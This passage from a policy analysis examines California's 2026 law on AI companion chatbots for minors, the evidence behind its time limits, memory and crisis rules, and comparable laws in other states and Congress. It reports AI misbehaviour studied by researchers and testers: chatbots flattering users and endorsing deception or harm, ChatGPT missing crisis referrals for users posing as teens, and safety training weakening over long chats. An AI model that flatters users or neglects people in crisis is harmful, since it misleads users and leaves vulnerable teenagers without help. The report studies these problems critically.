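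One of those lighter rules is SB 976, the 2024 social media law, which lets parents decide whether their children see personalized feeds. AB 1709, the new law on addictive features, goes further for users under 16. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that the package also penalizes technology companies for harm to children and lets families opt out of school laptops. Shekhovtsova doesn't oppose the whole package, and praises its protections for students and for adults who want to remove childhood videos that their parents posted for money.

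The complaint about timing is fair. SB 243 had been in force for only eight months when Newsom signed Adam's Law, and SB 976's age checks hadn't begun. But legislators would have learned little by waiting for SB 243's first reports, because a rise in crisis referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that chatbots had become better at detecting it. A lack of data on the earlier laws also doesn't show that chatbots are safe for children.

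Reason Foundation would leave more decisions to parents. Its *California doesn’t need new age restrictions on social media* calls the state's existing age signal a more targeted solution than age restrictions. In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the foundation asks for testable requirements based on concrete product features. It also opposes a bill in Congress that would start children's accounts at maximum protection, arguing in *The Senate’s CHATBOT ACT could undermine privacy and free speech* that this would freeze product design and assume one model suits every chatbot.

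These positions support different conclusions about Adam's Law. A one-hour limit is very concrete and testable, but it is also the kind of default the foundation doesn't want in a statute.

Relying on parents also has a practical problem. The California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls*, a background paper for a legislative hearing, found that existing controls are underused, hard to navigate and often ineffective. Common Sense Media says in *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens* that most families get no help from parental controls because people don't understand or adopt them. Adam's Law also lets parents decide about time and memory, but it requires parents who want fewer limits to act, rather than those who want more.

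### How many teenagers use chatbots for company

Published figures range from about one in eight teenagers to nearly three in four. The low figure comes from Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), a survey of Americans aged 13 to 17 in fall 2025. It found that 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, compared with 57% who had used one to find information and 54% to get help with schoolwork. Of the 1,458 teenagers surveyed, 64% had used a chatbot and more than a quarter used one daily, according to Scientific American's *Teen AI Chatbot Use Surges, Raising Mental Health Concerns*.

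The high figure comes from a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025, which found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once, but only about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships. FOX 29's *ChatGPT gave dangerous advice to teens in watchdog test, new report finds* overstated the result by summarizing it as more than 70% using chatbots "for companionship". Common Sense Media itself rounded the 72% up to "three in four" when it urged Newsom to sign AB 1064.

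Pew's question is closer to what Adam's Law is about, and even 12% is a lot of children. California has roughly 2.5 million residents aged 13 to 17, so if they resemble teenagers elsewhere, about 300,000 have gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. Adults aren't very different. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of adults told Pew they used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship.

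The case for special rules for children therefore depends more on how children respond to chatbots than on how many use them this way. Common Sense Media found that 13- and 14-year-olds were significantly more likely than older teenagers to trust a chatbot's advice, according to KPUG's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that 33% of teenagers who used AI companions had at least once chosen one over a person for a serious conversation. Neither finding shows whether the teenagers were worse off afterward.

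### What happens when testers pose as teenagers

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the October test that also found ChatGPT failing to switch users who said they were 13 out of adult accounts. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teenage version on August 18, 2026, and half after. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named professional. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to offer one in more than a quarter of the cases that called for one, but it did refuse explicit sexual role-play.

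The testers also linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and some of the test accounts hadn't been. The lack of alerts on those accounts is therefore weak evidence, but others had been linked for longer and produced no alerts either.

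Accounts that testers used for weeks did better. One, registered to a 13-year-old, produced two alerts after the launch, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. That may be right, but the long tests produced only four alerts, too few to show what triggers them.

The test has other weaknesses. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not explain the difference in results. Common Sense Media didn't measure whether its scorers agreed with one another, and it isn't a neutral party because it sponsored AB 1064 and supported Adam's Law. Still, the problem doesn't seem limited to one company or one test. In November 2025, Common Sense Media reported failures in ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI across conditions including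 anxiety, eating disorders and psychosis.

Scripted tests can't show how often real teenagers receive such replies or what happens to them afterward. That hardly matters for the crisis response protocol, because the law will require a referral, and a chatbot that misses a quarter of the cases psychiatrists picked out needs fixing whether or not anyone has measured the resulting harm. Such tests are much weaker evidence on whether a friendly chatbot makes a teenager lonelier over a year.

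### Flattery, loneliness and distress

The best experiment on flattery involved adults. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 AI models with people responding to similar situations. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than the people did, and they often did so when users described deceiving or harming someone. In experiments with about 2,400 participants, people who had a single conversation with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to resolve it. They also preferred the flattering model.

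In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the technology think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues against rules on sycophancy because users prefer sycophantic models even when the advice is bad. Ambrose's evidence is a *Science* study, apparently the same one. This is an odd reason to leave flattery alone, because if people can't tell that pleasant advice is making them behave worse, their enjoyment of it is part of the problem, and children are unlikely to be better judges than adults.

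Still, the study is poor support for the rule California enacted. It measured whether a chatbot sided with the user, but the final law covers only excessive praise. An earlier draft's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies, which Ambrose criticized in August, was closer to what the researchers tested.

The most useful study on loneliness is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. It randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice chatbots and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot tended to finish the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of time, so some people may have talked to the chatbot more because they were having a bad month.

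Companies have the largest samples. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Common Sense Media reports that ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users as of September 2026. At the same rate, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week. OpenAI chose the definitions and did the counting, and the figure covers users of all ages. It is good evidence that crisis protocols will be needed often, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people already in trouble may turn to it for help.

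The lawsuits have the opposite weakness. The Raines' complaint describes one boy's conversations in detail, and if a court accepts that account, the case will show that a chatbot can contribute to a death. But even 33 suits can't show how often that happens, because they include only families who discovered the chats, blamed the company and found a lawyer.

### Evidence that chatbots help teenagers

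Ambrose argues that chatbots can offer support at hours when friends and family aren't available, and that more than 122 million Americans live in areas short of mental health professionals. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 people aged 12 to 21, led by RAND's Ryan McBain, about 13% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 93% of those said it had helped at least somewhat.

That is a high rate, but it measures satisfaction, and the participants in the *Science* experiments also liked the advice that made them less willing to apologize. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. It found that talking to an AI companion reduced adults' loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Its longest experiment lasted a week, so it doesn't contradict the four-week trial. A conversation can cheer someone up that day even if hours of conversation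 every day leave them with fewer friends months later.

Help with schoolwork is the more common benefit, but its value depends on what the chatbot does. ChatGPT's Study mode is meant to guide students with hints and questions. Common Sense Media reports that testers asked ChatGPT to complete assignments in 80 runs with Study mode off. A reminder about the mode appeared in 91% of the runs, but ChatGPT did the work in all of them. A student who uses Study mode as intended may learn a good deal, but one rushing to finish an essay probably won't.

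### Time limits, memory and AI reminders

No study in this literature tested the one-hour or two-hour limit on teenagers. The MIT and OpenAI trial gives some reason to worry about heavy use, but it can't show that shorter sessions would make anyone less lonely, and it gives no basis for choosing two hours over one or three. Ambrose calls time limits set by government a blunt tool, says children can evade them by opening extra accounts, and argues that research doesn't support calling chatbots addictive.

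A better argument for the one-hour session limit doesn't depend on addiction. OpenAI has admitted that its safety training can weaken in long conversations, so the limit might keep some children out of the conversations where a chatbot is least reliable. But that is a reason to start a new chat, not necessarily to make the child stop using the chatbot, and it doesn't justify the two-hour daily limit.

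The evidence for turning memory off by default is thinner and comes mostly from users' accounts of their own experience, as in the study by Namvarpour and colleagues. A chatbot without memory would plausibly be harder to get attached to. A proper test would randomly assign teenagers to a chatbot that remembers them or one that doesn't, then follow both groups for months. Common Sense Media's testers kept memory on by default in their teenage accounts, so their results don't allow that comparison.

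Switching memory off also makes a chatbot a worse tutor, because it forgets the mistakes a student made last week. The setting is easier to defend on limited evidence because parents can reverse it, but teenagers without a linked parent can't.

**Reminders that the chatbot is not human** have the weakest case as a way to prevent attachment, since users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt guilt and grief even though they knew their companions were artificial. Ambrose expects users to ignore the reminders as they ignore cookie banners. But reminders can be worth having even if they don't prevent attachment. Ambrose accepts that children are less able than adults to distinguish the real from the imaginary, and a nine-year-old may need to be told that the chatbot isn't human. A reminder imposes almost no burden and takes nothing away from the child, so it needs much less evidence than a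 rule that ends a conversation.

### Whether California should have waited

Supporters answer the demand for proof by pointing to social media. Common Sense Media's *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* notes that Frances Haugen, a Facebook engineer, revealed internal evidence of harm to children in September 2021, 17 years after Facebook launched and 11 years after Instagram took off. Advocates thought the revelations would move Congress to protect children online. On this view, a state that waits for conclusive studies will get them after a generation of children has grown up with chatbots. Newsom argued similarly when he signed the package, saying "as innovation moves faster our protections must keep pace", according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026).

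The comparison assumes that social media turned out to be as harmful as advocates feared, which critics dispute. EFF's *The Science is Not Settled* (2026) describes the research behind this year's social media bills as "shockingly shaky". Researchers have had even less time to study chatbots. Linthicum's *AI Companions* (2026) presents a Stanford report, published five days after Newsom signed Adam's Law, that describes the technology as moving faster than the research on it. Common Sense Media's chief executive, James Steyer, overstated the evidence in 2025 when he said "the research is clear" that AI companions are unsafe for everyone under 18.

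The comparison is more persuasive on the question of who has the evidence. Haugen's documents mattered because Facebook had studied its effects on children and outsiders hadn't seen the results. OpenAI and its competitors can likewise see which teenagers talk to chatbots for four hours a day and whether they start writing about suicide more often, while outside researchers rely on surveys and tests with fictional teenage users. Requiring crisis referrals before the research is complete was reasonable, and even Ambrose supports them. Imposing the daily time limit this early is harder to justify unless someone checks whether it works.

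The legislature made that checking harder when it cut researchers' access to audit data and the Attorney General's yearly report. The law will still create one good opportunity for research, because operators may turn memory on by default once a child is 16. Researchers could compare teenagers just below that age with those just above it, who should otherwise be much alike. They would have to account for AB 1709's social media restrictions, which also stop at 16, and for the parent's power to shut off a younger child's access. They would also need usage data that the law doesn't require operators to provide.

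## New York, Colorado and Congress: whether the law becomes a national model

When the legislature passed Adam's Law, Steve Padilla said it stood to become "the national blueprint", and Buffy Wicks predicted that it would be a model for the country, according to the California State Senate press release. OpenAI's Ann O'Leary wrote that it would "set the standard for AI youth safety", Forlini reported. Supporters have made similar claims about legislation in other states. Healthier Colorado titled its May press release *Colorado Now Has the Strongest Conversational AI Child Safety Law* (2026). In June, Common Sense Media (2026), which also supported Adam's Law, called New York's bill "a model for other states to follow".

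A state law can spread when companies apply its rules everywhere, other states copy it, or Congress adopts it. To count as California's influence, the rules that spread should be ones that other states didn't already have. That excludes AI notices and suicide protocols, which twelve states required before Newsom signed Adam's Law, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The risk assessments, outside audits and default time limits are better candidates, since Tobey and colleagues described all three in September as unique to California.

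Adam's Law has plenty of competition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026. Judging by Tobey and colleagues' list, ten states passed their first companion chatbot laws that year, and California and New York each added a second.

| | Adam's Law | New York | Colorado | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Nearly any generative AI that holds a conversation | Public services that mainly simulate human conversation | Any chatbot that simulates human conversation |
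| Age | Determine it, or protect everyone | Determine it, or remove the banned features for everyone | Estimate it | No duty to estimate it |
| What the chatbot may say to minors | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct | Ban on 12 kinds of feature | Feasible or reasonable measures against sexual content and emotional dependence | No chatbot foreseeably capable of listed harms |
| Default time limits | One hour a session, two hours a day | None | None | None |
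| Risk assessments and outside audits | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Main duties begin | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | 2027 |

### New York's longer list of bans

New York's legislature had approved its bill by June 5, months before SB 1119 reached its final form, so New York didn't copy California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the New York law on October 28, seven weeks after Newsom signed Adam's Law.

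The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers far more products than Adam's Law does, because it includes chatbots that aren't capable of meeting anyone's social needs and has no exception for video game characters. Operators may not give minors a chatbot that suggests it has human emotions, implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, offers personal opinions or flatters the user. The attorney general can add to this list by regulation. The January draft, *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), would also have stopped a chatbot from calling itself "I".

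Several of these rules are stricter than California's. Adam's Law covers only excessive praise, while New York bans any flattery. New York also bans chatbots from posing as fictional characters who are human, which would include playing Romeo for a student learning the part of Juliet. It is arguable whether California's law forbids this.

New York's memory rule could be dangerous because, unlike Adam's Law, it has no exception for safety. A chatbot may not use what a minor said about her health or personal life in any earlier session, and a parent can't change that. If Nora lived in Buffalo and wrote that she had hurt herself, the chatbot couldn't take that into account the next day. An operator could argue that the rule doesn't cover a separate monitoring system, since that isn't a feature of the chatbot, but a child's safety shouldn't depend on that argument.

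The two states' rules on age are nearly the same. A New York operator must remove the banned features for everyone or use an approved method to establish that a user isn't a minor. The wording is awkward because the law also defines a covered minor as someone the operator actually knows is a minor. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version from the Business Council, a New York business group, criticized that contradiction. It also argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools, which was Newsom's reason for vetoing AB 1064.

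LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, considers the California and New York laws the most comprehensive so far. Gluck describes California's law as a system of assessments, testing, audits and parental controls, and New York's as a set of broad prohibitions, some of them poorly defined. Her criticism of New York's definitions is fair, because a tutoring program that tells a 16-year-old "I'm your math tutor" may be claiming a professional relationship.

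### Who can sue

Only the state attorney general can enforce New York's law, which carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

The January draft of New York's bill would have let injured people sue, and it contained the presumption about causation that some advocates wanted California to copy. New York dropped both provisions before passing the bill, so California now gives families more than New York does. New York kept versions of the other two terms those advocates wanted. Companies can't use contracts to escape liability, and affiliated companies can each be liable for the whole amount if they structured themselves to avoid paying.

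Colorado put its chatbot law in its consumer protection act, which the state attorney general enforces. The introduced version of the bill, posted on the Colorado General Assembly site, set a penalty of $1,000 per violation.

### Colorado's age rules and Connecticut's revival of a vetoed idea

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the state's law on May 29. It requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate users' ages, according to the official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The protections for minors then apply to users the operator knows to be minors. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) explains draft regulations on acceptable methods for estimating age and on how the state will decide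 whether an operator willfully ignored clear evidence of a user's age.

These regulations are nearly as late as California's. The state issued a revised draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. Final rules are due shortly before the law takes effect on January 1. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that such a promise isn't binding and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. EPIC, Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America wanted stronger rules.

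Eichen and Leong expect that largely the same age-estimation techniques will satisfy both California's and Colorado's laws, so a company could build one system for both states. Colorado enacted the requirement first, however, so California's law deserves little credit for it.

Colorado's law also has two useful provisions that Adam's Law lacks. It bans points and similar rewards that encourage minors to use a chatbot more. From July 2027, it also requires operators to send the attorney general yearly reports, which the state will publish, according to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Conversational AI Service Operator Requirements* (2026). The attorney general can require figures on how well the safeguards work, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Californians may learn more about their children's chatbots from Colorado's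 reports than from California's audit summaries.

Connecticut instead forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, according to Tobey and colleagues. This test, which will be law in 2027, is very close to the one in AB 1064, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. The listed harms include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. Newsom's fear of an unintended ban will look justified if operators respond by shutting out Connecticut's teenagers, and exaggerated if they keep serving them.

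### Would companies use one standard everywhere?

A company may find it cheaper to build one children's version for the whole country than one for each state. That is most likely for work it does once per product. If OpenAI assesses a new model's risks to children in California and fixes a problem, it has little reason to leave the problem in place for children in Ohio. It also has little reason to limit a better crisis protocol to California.

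Time limits are different because they reduce use, and an operator can switch them on for California accounts alone. Restrictions on memory could also reduce use, since many users prefer a chatbot that remembers them. New York's law makes it easier to treat users differently by state because it excludes those who are physically outside New York. A single national version that met every state's rules would follow New York on what a chatbot may say and California on testing, time limits and audits, so California's law would be a partial model at best.

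Nobody can observe the law's effect outside California yet, because its main duties haven't begun. From July 2027, observers can test for it by checking whether a 15-year-old's account in Ohio also stops after an hour.

### Will other states copy the text?

Most state legislatures reconvene in January, and Gluck told the Associated Press that other states could use either California's or New York's approach as a model (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

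Adam's Law is harder to copy than New York's law because it depends on other California laws. The age signal comes from the Digital Age Assurance Act, the fallback standard from the 2024 social media law, and the rules for auditors from AB 1405. A state that copied only the chatbot chapter would have to replace all three. New York's law also refers to another statute for age checks, but it includes a substitute in case the regulations aren't ready, and the whole bill is five pages long.

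Pending bills in other states don't necessarily follow California's law. Michigan's SB 760, which has passed one chamber, includes age assurance and lets private individuals sue, but requires neither a risk assessment nor an audit, according to the Future of Privacy Forum tracker. *Parent Advocates Seeking AI Chatbot Protections in Colorado* (Wilson, 2026) reports that parents whose children were harmed want a stronger Colorado law in 2027. They object that the phrase "reasonable measures" gives companies too much discretion. California's rules on chatbot replies use the same phrase, so these parents may prefer New York's flat bans.

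McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products. If those exemptions covered general assistants, the rules would not apply to the products that most teenagers use. Adam's Law does apply to them, so its definition of which products are covered may be more useful than its audits to a state deciding what to borrow.

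### Congress

Congress has several bills on children and chatbots, and none appears to have become law. The SAFE KIDS Act looks closest to Adam's Law in scope. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it in June as a comprehensive federal framework for child safety, privacy and parental control, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). That was two months before California settled its final text, so the bill can't have been copied from the enacted law. Another bipartisan bill, from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted, would require parental safeguards and forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or engage in romance with minors, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

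The House and Senate disagree about how strict to be. In August, a Senate committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless". The committee voted unanimously for one of the four, the Kids Online Safety Act, but Hagen (2026) notes in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the Senate would still have to work out its differences with the House.

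This Congress ends in early January, and bills that haven't passed by then will have to start again. On November 17, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that some senators hope to attach online safety measures to the yearly defense bill. The measure already in the Senate's version would help victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms, but it is not a companion chatbot law.

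### What could override it

Congress could also override Adam's Law. A federal law can set a minimum standard that states may exceed, or it can bar states from passing stricter rules. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" could lead to either. A weak federal chatbot law that barred stricter state rules would be the worst outcome for Adam's Law, because it would replace the audits and time limits with weaker requirements.

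Ambrose makes the best argument for a single rule, warning that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children well. The differences over flattery and memory show that the problem is real. This argument supports a good national law, but it doesn't justify suspending state laws while Congress fails to pass one.

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 meant to override state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). An executive order can't cancel a state statute, so this one relied on lawsuits against states and pressure over federal funds. It directed officials to exempt child safety laws from the legislation they were to propose to Congress, but didn't exempt those laws from the lawsuits.

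In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe AI models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). As of early December, no federal statute has overridden Adam's Law. If Congress overrides state AI laws, what California keeps will depend heavily on the wording of any exception for child safety. Adam's Law should fit such an exception easily, since nearly all its duties protect children. SB 243 might not, because most of what remains of it protects users of every age. California could then keep its time limits for teenagers but lose the suicide protocol for adults.
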